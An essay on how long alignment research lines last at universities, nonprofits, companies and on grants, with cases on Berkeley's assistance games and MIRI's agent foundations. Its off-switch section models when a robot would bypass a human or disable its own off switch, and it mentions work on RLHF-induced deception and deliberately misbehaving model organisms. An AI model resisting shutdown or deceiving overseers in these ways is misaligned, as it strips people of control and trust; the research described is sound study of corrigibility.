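# Whether universities, nonprofits, AI companies or independent grants keep alignment research lines going longest

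## What a research line is and how to measure how long it lasts

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A few people outside universities began working on it in the early 2000s. Today the field includes professors and their students, nonprofit institutes, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, government institutes, and individuals living on personal grants. Much of the work is slow. A mathematical theory of agents, or a method for reading the inner workings of a neural network, may need ten years or more, which is longer than most grants, doctorates and company strategies last. Each kind of institution has supporters who say it is the place where such work can continue. Comparing their claims requires defining what counts as one research line and how to measure how long it lasts.

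### Lines, teams, organisations and careers

A research line is a question, a set of methods and a body of results that later work extends. It can continue after a team, an organisation or a researcher's career ends. A company may dissolve a team, for example, and its members may continue the same work elsewhere. An organisation may also last for decades but change its subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent years on the mathematics of agents but had become a policy organisation by the time of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

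The "Shallow review" series, a yearly list of who is working on what, is the closest thing the field has to a register of research lines. It groups work by "research agenda", which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations, with similar methods, similar aims or social ties between the people involved. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is a very coherent agenda by this definition. "Iterative alignment", developers' everyday adjustment of their models, also counts, although it has no leader. A research line is a stricter unit because later work has to use the earlier results, so social ties are not enough.

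The more broadly a research line is defined, the longer it appears to last. In the first edition, from 2023, the editor remarked that the active agendas had changed completely in five years, unless they were grouped under very vague headings. A narrow technique tracked at a company will therefore look short-lived compared with a whole subject tracked at a university, even if the two institutions are equally stable.

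### The homes

A research line's home is the kind of institution that pays for it. The table gives the usual arrangements, but there are many exceptions.

| Home | Who pays | Who can stop the work | Usual commitment | How newcomers enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | The university, public research agencies, foundations | The professor, or a funder when a grant runs out | Grants of three to five years, doctorates of four to six, tenure without an end date | As doctoral students and postdocs |
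| Nonprofit | Foundations and private donors | Its leaders, or a large donor | One to three years of funding | Through hiring and fellowships |
| AI company | Investors and customers | Executives, at any time | No fixed term | Through hiring and residencies |
| Independent grant | A fund or a private donor | The funder, by not renewing, or the researcher | A year or less | By application, often after a training programme |
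| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers, legislators or the director | One budget period, from one year to a few | Through hiring and secondment |

Tenure protects a professor's freedom to continue a research line, but it does not pay for anyone else to work on it. Universities also take in doctoral students each year, who learn the line and may continue it in new posts or drop it when they graduate.

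A nonprofit can take on work that suits nobody else. The 2024 review says that the projects of FAR AI, a research nonprofit, are too big for academics or independent researchers and do not fully match the interests of the companies. But a nonprofit's research lines are vulnerable to a strategy pivot, a decision by the organisation's leaders to move people or money away from a line. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) tells donors that the institute does not intend to be "locked-in" to one known product, and that people who want to buy such a product should give it less. Nonprofits are also exposed to a funding cliff, a sudden loss of money when a funder collapses, withdraws or changes priorities.

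Companies have the most money and computing power, and they choose what to spend it on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found few or no company papers on safety by design, safety among several interacting AI systems, or "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them. It forecast little growth in companies' incentives to work on these areas. The forecast looks doubtful for model organisms, since the review already named Anthropic staff among those doing such work. A company may also impose a publication restriction, a rule or review process that delays results or keeps them private, which can make a continuing research line look abandoned from outside.

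An independent grant goes to a named researcher or a very small group working without an employer. The sums are small. In 2023, one researcher studying how predictions influence the events they predict had $33,200 in public grants, and a pair working on a formal definition of disempowerment had $60,300. Such sums pay for about a year of work or less.

According to the 2024 review, the British government institute had $16 million in announced funding and the American one had $10 million. The British institute had also survived a change of government, according to the review. Both institutes have since changed their names.

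### The measures

Five measures describe how a line has fared.

- Age: the years from the first public statement of the question and method to the latest work that extends them.
- Longest spell: the longest unbroken period in one home.
- Gaps: periods of a year or more without work on the line.
- Active researchers: how many people work on it at a given time. Public figures are rough, and the 2024 review often gives only a range such as 1–10 or 10–50 full-time workers.
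- Outside use: whether people who were never students, colleagues or employees of the founding group build on the results. A citation in passing does not count.

A hypothetical research line runs at a university from 2016 to 2021, stops for a year, then resumes at a nonprofit in 2022 and is still running in 2026. The line is ten years old and has been active for nine of those years. Its longest completed spell is five years. Statisticians call the second spell censored because it has lasted four years so far and its final length is unknown.

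Leaving out a censored spell, or treating it as finished, makes spells look shorter than they are. Suppose another line had a single spell of two years and then stopped, which makes three spells in all. Leaving out the spell that is still running gives lengths of two and five years, with a median of 3.5. Counting it as ended in 2026 gives two, four and five, with a median of four. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for such data, includes the running spell for the four years in which an observer could have seen it end, then drops it without recording an end. One of the three spells ended at two years, so the estimated share lasting longer is two thirds. That share doesn't change until the one remaining spell ends at five years, so the estimated median is five years. Three spells are far too few for a serious estimate, so the example shows only the direction of the error.

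### Why the answer is easy to get wrong

People forget the lines that ended early. Suppose new lines had started at a steady rate from 2013 to 2023, and someone at the end of 2023 listed those still running. The list would include half of the lines that last five years but only a tenth of those that last one, so it would overstate how long lines last in any home. The "Shallow review" also mostly captures work that has already produced a paper or a manifesto, so an idea that someone tried for six months on a grant and dropped may leave no trace.

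A new home cannot yet have kept a research line going for long. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, so by late 2026 the longest either could have kept a line is about five years for Anthropic and three for the institute. MIRI, founded in 2000, has had time for some lines to last much longer and for others to fail. A fair comparison therefore looks at lines of equal age, counting how many of those that reached their third year in a home also reached their fifth.

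A line may also deserve to end because its question has been answered, someone has shown that the approach cannot work, or a better method exists. But a line can continue long after others have lost interest, because a professor has tenure or a donor is loyal. Length is evidence of a home's stability, while outside use better indicates whether the work was worth continuing.

### Ending, renaming and absorption

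A research line has ended when nobody extends it under any name. If it is renamed, the same work continues under a new label, so its age is still counted from the original start. A line is absorbed when other people take over its question and answer it with their own methods, often in their own terminology, which is harder to spot. With quantilizers, for example, it is hard to tell which of these has happened.

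A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that optimises only up to a point. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed it in 2015. The system starts from a trusted distribution of actions, for example the actions a human might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's article, states that the expected cost is guaranteed to be at most ten times that of the trusted distribution when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01.

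Choosing only from the top tenth multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten. If the trusted distribution has a one in a million chance of producing a disastrous action, the quantilizer has at most a one in a hundred thousand chance of taking it. A system that maximises utility has no such limit, since it may always choose an action that the trusted distribution almost never produces. Taylor also found weaknesses in the method, which depends entirely on the choice of distribution and does poorly in repeated games, where the factor of ten can apply again in every round.

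Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning have a similar problem, because the reward only approximates what they want. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model before this training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

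π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of output y, R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods reweight a starting distribution. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of outputs above the cutoff by 1/q and of those below it by zero. The KL penalty has no cutoff, and an output's weight grows exponentially with its reward. The safety guarantees differ because a quantilizer never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1/q, whatever the utility function, while the KL penalty can multiply it by as much as exp(r/β), where r is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

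The resemblance between the KL penalty and quantilization does not show that one came from the other. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) cite Jaques, Ziegler, Stiennon and others for the KL penalty, and cite quantilization separately as a closely related approach. Their main result concerns dependence on the starting distribution, a weakness that quantilizers share. In unfamiliar situations, a model that has learned to predict a trustworthy person must assign some probability to simple actions that person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely while the KL divergence stays small.

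The practical question behind quantilizers, how to optimise without straying too far from trusted behaviour, now has a large literature under another name, so absorption is a fair description of what happened to the question. It fits the method less well. One can imitate a quantilizer by drawing many outputs from a language model and choosing at random among the best, but an author working on risk-averse AI still called training a quantilizer an open problem in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

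A research line that seems dead may also have been renamed. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 review, lists quantilizers among the ideas that seem to be dead. But the main 2023 list kept an entry for "mild optimisation", which aims to make AI "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result, and MIRI presented quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. The 2025 list from Arb Research, the firm behind the series, still had the entry, with four outputs. The *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, dates Taylor's first post to September 2015, and the latest work on quantilizers that Cohen and colleagues cite is from 2019. The line lasted about four years by those dates, or about ten if mild optimisation is the same line.

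### What the field records about abandoned work

The first "Shallow review" said the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, which ideas people had abandoned or renamed, and why. It included a list of dead ideas, but most entries had no explanation. A few gave a successor. For example, "impact measures", which penalise a system for side effects, had turned into "power aversion". A place on the list was not always final. The 2023 appendix said that debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, was now called something else, but the 2025 edition lists debate under its old name with six outputs.

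The 2024 edition illustrates the difference between a research line and a team. Its list of inactive work included "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team. When a reader asked whether the team was gone too, the reply was that the agenda was still active elsewhere.

By 2025 the review's record of current work was much better. It had about 800 links, up from some 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, and counted the outputs of each agenda. The compilers also checked with the people involved before moving most of the inactive agendas to the "graveyard". But the review still lacked reasons for abandonment. For example, the graveyard includes half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and "Science of Evals", the study of how to test models, with no account of what happened to either.

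Two changes made it harder to follow a line from year to year. The classification is specific to 2025, according to the series' *Methodology* page, and the compilers stopped collecting public funding figures. A reader from AE Studio, a company with an alignment programme, also reported that three of its outputs were listed with correct links but invented titles. The 2025 edition therefore addresses only part of the 2023 complaint. It is a good guide to what was active in a given year, but the history of a line has to come from its own papers, funders and people.

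### How the seven cases were chosen

The seven cases cover universities, nonprofits, companies and independent grants, as well as some moves between them. Assistance games are the university case, agent foundations is the nonprofit case, and OpenAI's safety teams and mechanistic interpretability are the company cases. Debate moved between employers, and singular learning theory moved from a mathematics department to a nonprofit. The seventh case pairs natural abstractions with the learning-theoretic agenda, both of which relied on grants to individuals. Government institutes have no case of their own because they are too new.

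These cases were chosen by hand, with knowledge of how they turned out, from work prominent enough to leave a public record. They can't show what share of research lines survive in each setting, and they provide almost no evidence about lines that failed in their first year. They also can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the subject, because mathematics needs little funding beyond salaries, experiments on large models need expensive computers, and the two tend to be done in different settings. Base rates have to come from statistical studies of scientific careers. A single case can still refute a claim that some setting never keeps a line going, and show in detail what interrupted the work and who resumed it.

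## Assistance games at Berkeley: a line carried by doctoral students

### The case for universities

When the alignment researcher David Krueger accepted a tenure-track post at Cambridge, he explained in *AI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) why he preferred it to working at a company. His first reason was that, by his quick estimate, an academic can train about ten new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three. He also thought that tenure offers much better job security than a technology company does, and that companies tolerate little outspoken advocacy from their staff.

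*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, argues from the student's side and mainly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and then founded the nonprofit FAR AI. He thinks a doctorate is usually the best training for a research lead, meaning someone who comes up with research ideas and decides which to pursue. A student has funding and a good deal of freedom for three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky agendas. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often judge it as soon as the student proposes it, so students learn faster than people who work alone.

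*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for more peer-reviewed papers because publishing forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and because the public relies on universities to tell knowledge from quackery.

On this view, tenure and a steady supply of students can keep research on an unfashionable question going for decades. Assistance games are a good test of that claim. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on them since 2016, and Berkeley has been the main center of that research throughout.

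### How an assistance game works

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot (or any other AI system), who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what that reward depends on, so the robot has to learn it during the game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game formally. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Both players know how likely each value of θ was at the start, but only the human sees the actual value.

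Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using this for alignment. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot pursue the person's reward on the person's behalf. The second is harder to fix. The method assumes that people do a task as efficiently as they can while the robot watches, but the most efficient way to do a task is often a poor way to teach it.

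In their example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot sees what she made and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with no idea of her preferences, and assumed she was just making what she valued most, would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She teaches and the robot learns because this raises the reward they share, though the rules don't require either to do so.

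### The off switch

The line's best-known result concerns whether a robot would let someone turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The options then have these expected values:

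- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a human who knows the true value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Waiting beats the next best option by 4, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

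The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, and the advantage disappears once ε reaches 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good loses by waiting for anyone who might err. The 2016 paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch. The robot's deference therefore depends on its own uncertainty and on whether the human's judgment is good enough.

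### Ten years of papers

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student when he wrote both 2016 papers with his three supervisors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Later authors also credit Alan Fern and colleagues, who in 2014 described an assistant that does not know its user's goal. But Fern's group treated the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the assistant. The Berkeley question and method date from June 2016.

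That August, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million the same month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Smitha Milli began her doctorate in 2017 and led the paper "Should Robots be Obedient?" that year.

The next problem was computation. The first paper had turned the two-player game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, who had to choose a human action for every possible preference at once. With five actions and ten preferences, there are almost ten million combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already has full information. Its method also works for humans who are not perfectly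 rational. In 2020 Rohin Shah, another Berkeley student, and colleagues widened the definition of the game to cover players who see only part of the world. They argued that learning a reward while acting works better than learning it first and acting on it afterwards.

Work on the line then became sparser. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) puts assistance games first among CHAI's research areas for the year to April 2023, when CHAI students published 32 papers. But none of the papers it lists has the term in its title, and their subjects include recommender systems, flaws in Go-playing programs and reward learning. In 2022, the CHAI students Rachel Freedman and Gleave showed that the main off-switch results hold only if giving human feedback is no burden.

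In 2024 two papers went back to an assumption of the early work, that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that a robot may otherwise do better by not asking. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

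| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues found that telling the human more, the obvious remedy, can make the assistant defer less.

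Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, proved that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes limit what the human sees. For example, the assistant may be able to share something it knows only through actions the human can see, or the human may make more mistakes when she has all the facts. These two papers are strong evidence of the line's continuity, because a new group of students found where the founding theorem stops holding.

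Earlier assistance games had about ten possible preferences or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

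In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the human's next actions and the rewards, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to plan. In tests on new houses, a simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 block placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8%, and the human needed only 158. The assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7.2% for the best version of PPO. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the approach to train language models, but their experiments are all in Minecraft.

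Two papers from July 2026 continue the work on computation. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which preferences can change every round. Ten preferences and ten actions for each player allow 10^20 pairs of strategies, too many to try. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses robots that must decide while working with someone, for which the exact methods are still too slow. It solves the game exactly when a single step is enough to reveal what the human wants.

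The line is now ten years old, and work on it continues at Berkeley, with more limited use elsewhere. Two Carnegie Mellon researchers co-wrote the paper on observation interference, but with a Berkeley student and Russell. The off-switch game has spread further, perhaps because it is such a small model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it in standard game-theoretic terms. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) added a human who communicates her preferences and a robot that estimates them by machine learning, and again found that a robot facing an imperfect human will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

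### CHAI's size and money

CHAI's *Our People* lists 21 graduate students, seven research fellows and ten core faculty members, some of them at other universities, though several entries are years old. Mark Nitzberg is executive director, and Russell's 2023 report names him as its author and as faculty director. At least one of the listed doctoral students started in each year from 2019 to 2025, so the intake has been steady. But the centre has grown well beyond assistance games, the line it began with. Only three of the 21 graduate student profiles mention them. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), an event for about 250 people, suggested 15 poster topics, one of which covered both assistance games and human-AI collaboration.

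CHAI's money has come mainly from private donors. Russell's 2023 report describes the centre as supported by gifts from independent donors who share its aim, and calls an October 2022 workshop, paid for by the National Science Foundation, its first with government funding. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, employs Russell's assistant. Private funding gives the centre some protection from the cuts to US federal science funding since 2025, although its students are more exposed. Cassidy Laidlaw, who led AssistanceZero, for example, holds a fellowship from the Department of Defense. The larger risk for CHAI itself is a sudden drop in funding, which being based at a university does not prevent.

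### Where the students went

| Student | Work on assistance games | Doctoral study | Post listed by CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Led both 2016 papers | 2013–2020 | Professor at MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Co-wrote the 2018 paper | 2013–2018 | Professor at Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | Led the 2020 paper | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli | Led the 2017 paper | 2017–2022 | Meta |
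| Scott Emmons | Co-wrote both 2024 papers | Not listed | Google DeepMind |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Led AssistanceZero | From 2020 | Still a student |
| Mark Bedaywi | Co-wrote the 2024 off-switch paper and the 2026 learning paper | From 2024 | Still a student |

None of the five who left co-wrote AssistanceZero or the 2026 learning paper, but some took related interests with them. Fisac planned to study at Princeton how AI systems can use models of human thinking to interact safely with people, which is close to the original question. Emmons has worked on how training from human feedback can lead to deception when an AI system sees more than the human does, a problem very like the one in his 2024 papers. These are neighbouring subjects, though, and the main papers on assistance games still come from Berkeley.

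The line has not spread much through new professorships. Of the 16 former doctoral students whose later posts are listed on CHAI's page, three became professors, six went to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, five went to nonprofits and two went to other companies. The list omits at least Andrea Bajcsy, who is named in Russell's 2023 report and became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Those who left for companies and nonprofits may do valuable safety work, which is part of what Krueger hoped for, but they have no doctoral students and mostly work on what their employers choose.

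### What the critics of academia get right

Replies to the forum post object that academics have to publish, so they choose quick problems that current systems allow instead of the core difficulty. The history of assistance games partly supports this. Hadfield-Menell and his supervisors warned in 2016 that their simplified planning problem might still be very hard to solve. For most of the next nine years, their successors changed the assumptions of small games, which makes for a self-contained paper, and did little to make the games larger. Better tools also mattered, since AlphaZero only appeared in 2017. Laidlaw's project appeared in the fifth year of a doctorate, so Berkeley let at least one student attempt something large.

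Another commenter doubts that money given to universities would fund AI safety work at all. They suspect that if a donor endowed a chair in AI safety, the university would spend the money on what its professors were already doing and add the words "AI safety" to the press release. They would judge a specific project led by Russell on its merits, like any other.

The length of a doctorate is a more serious problem. Gleave and colleagues estimate that it takes about five years to become a research lead, and concede that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. They also say that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental work, and that a doctorate does little to teach them whether a result matters for safety. Krueger thought academia became clearly the best choice if advanced AI was five to ten years away, or ten to fifteen for someone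 only starting a doctorate. He wrote this no later than March 2021, so his case for starting a doctorate then depended on advanced AI arriving no earlier than about 2031.

Meanwhile, companies settled on another way to make AI assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as an algorithm for solving assistance games. If that is right, companies have taken up much of the research question and answered it in their own way. Laidlaw and colleagues see RLHF as a rival to assistance games, because people can rate unhelpful answers highly and because the method gives a model little reason to ask what its user wants. Testing assistance games on large language models takes computing power that universities rarely have. Laidlaw's group designed its Minecraft game so that academic laboratories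 could afford to use it. A commenter on Krueger's post had foreseen the difficulty for language research and suggested that professors in that field might matter only through the students they send to companies. Krueger replied that professors could work with industry or press for government money, and that he was more optimistic than most about toy problems.

Tenure protects less than its defenders suggest, partly because it comes so late. Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in 2013 and was due to start as an assistant professor in 2021, with the tenure decision still years away. Most students never get that far, and a commenter told Krueger that tenure-track posts at leading universities are hard to win. Tenure also doesn't keep professors in place. Abbeel worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, at the time of the first two papers, though he kept his Berkeley chair. The mathematician Daniel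 Murfet gave up a tenured post, and Krueger himself has moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal. Evidence from one centre cannot show how common such moves are.

Tenure kept this research line going at Berkeley, as its defenders say it does, but mainly through one professor, Russell. He co-wrote the papers of 2016, 2017 and 2018, both papers of 2024, AssistanceZero and the 2026 learning paper. Hadfield-Menell is the only student who led more than one of these. Students have done much of the work, but the line has lasted because Russell stayed and kept recruiting people to it. He finished his doctorate in 1986, so it will soon matter whether another professor takes up the line. The most likely candidate is Nika Haghtalab, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2026 paper and supervises Bedaywi jointly with Russell.

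## Agent foundations at MIRI: a line carried by nonprofit staff

### The case for a permanent staff

Doctoral students have to publish, and most leave after about five years. A nonprofit can keep paying the same researchers for as long as it has money and wants the work, and it can go years without requiring a paper or a product from them. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals, is a good test of this argument. MIRI turned to it in 2013. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), a guide for donors, described MIRI's subject as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce.

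In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, called its aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense (Soares, 2018). He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they had been confused about something and were now slightly less confused. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated and have no commercial value, and Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see no practical use in the work.

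He also thought that some confusions can be cleared up only after others have been, so progress takes many steps in a fixed order. That favours a small group whose members stay together and know each other's half-finished ideas. His model was Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. On this view, an institute should fund exploratory work like Faraday's and wait for the formal theory.

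### An agent inside its own world

Most mathematical models put the agent outside its world. A Go program reasons about a board that doesn't include the computer running the program. An AI system acting in the real world is part of that world. MIRI called this situation embedded agency. According to Soares, an embedded agent has no sharp boundary with its environment, is smaller than that environment, must reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) listed modelling such a world as one of five research areas.

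In the usual ideal of rational learning, an agent starts with a list of every way the world might be, gives each one a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent, has every computable world on its list. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of the worlds on the list contains AIXI. If two such agents met, neither could form a fully correct theory of the other.

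Adding worlds that contain the agent leads to paradox. Suppose an agent that must go left or right can look up what it is about to do, and always does the opposite. No definite answer can be correct. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probability of an agent's actions. It may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the figure in the question. When the agent asks whether its probability of going left is above one half, the oracle answers yes half the time. The agent then goes left exactly half the time, so the oracle's rules allow the random answer.

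Researchers still use the idea. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an oracle that gives agents access to the predictions of their own learning method, so that their list of worlds can include ones that contain such agents. It also proves that such an oracle exists. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites two of Fallenstein's 2015 papers.

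### What logical induction guarantees

An agent that is smaller than its world also can't work out every consequence of what it knows. But standard probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of every theorem, even those nobody has proved. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published MIRI's best-known result, which deals with logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what an agent already knows.

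*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, introduces the problem with FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too. If it doesn't find a proof in the time it has, it cannot act on a strong suspicion instead.

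A logical inductor assigns probabilities in such cases. It works like a stock market in which each sentence of arithmetic is a share, worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the inductor's probability for the sentence. Each day, a slow but reliable process publishes more theorems. The traders are computer programs, and the time each takes to choose its trades can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

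The guarantee is that no such trader can exploit the market, meaning that none can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Two examples show what this rules out:

- Suppose a sentence and its negation each cost 0.40. A trader can buy both for 0.80, and one of them must pay 1, so it gains 0.20 without risk. If the gap lasted forever, the profit would have no limit. The two prices must therefore come to add up to 1.
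- Suppose a fast program lists sentences that will all turn out to be theorems, but the market keeps pricing new ones at 0.60. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect 1 and buy the next. It never has more than 0.60 at stake and gains 0.40 each time. Prices for new sentences on the list must therefore rise towards 1, even if the proofs take far longer to appear.

The same guarantee implies that each price settles towards a limit and that these limits obey the laws of probability. If no fast method can predict a certain series of digits of π, the price of the claim that the next one is a 7 approaches 0.10. The inductor's prices for claims about its own prices also become accurate, which is useful for an agent that has to reason about itself. But these properties hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Soares said that machine learning researchers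 did not use logical induction and were not supposed to. He valued it because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

### MIRI's changes of direction

| Period | MIRI's main focus | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations | First agenda in 2014, logical induction in 2016 |
| 2017–2020 | New research that relied heavily on software engineering | Continued alongside |
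| 2021–2022 | A search for better plans | Continued with less support |
| 2023 onwards | Policy and public communication | Continued until June 2024 |

In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new projects grew out of ideas Fallenstein had begun developing about two years earlier. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, with a form of optimisation that people could understand and direct from the start. Much of the work was writing software, often in Haskell, to test theoretical intuitions.

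One reason for the change was recruitment. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to make use of only an unusual type of mathematician, whose taste in research very closely matched its own, but that good engineers could now contribute too. MIRI aimed to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019, and by late 2018 it had two more than before. Unlike a university, it had no yearly intake of doctoral students.

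In November 2018 MIRI also adopted a policy of keeping most results inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. One reason Soares gave was that a theory of how to direct optimisation might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory helped people invent machine learning. Another was that researchers who worried about this held back their own ideas, and reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep discussions private. He also said that explaining early work to outsiders took time, and he doubted that the outsiders gained much from it.

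He wrote that nobody involved expected the new research "to die soon". In December 2020 he announced that it had largely failed, and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to continue. The agent foundations researchers carried on. A MIRI staff member said in 2023 that their work had "stuttered" when the team went remote and its membership changed, but had been continuous.

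### Why the team left

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out its current strategy in January 2024. Its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that objective, and research would probably have a lower priority than either. Stewart (2024) reported in *April 2024 Newsletter* that Soares had moved from chief executive to president as part of the change, and that MIRI was hiring more communications staff. One of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed in a note to the strategy, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term.

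MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (14 June 2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic that such work could yield significant results in time. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away, which would leave too little time for a research programme that needs decades.

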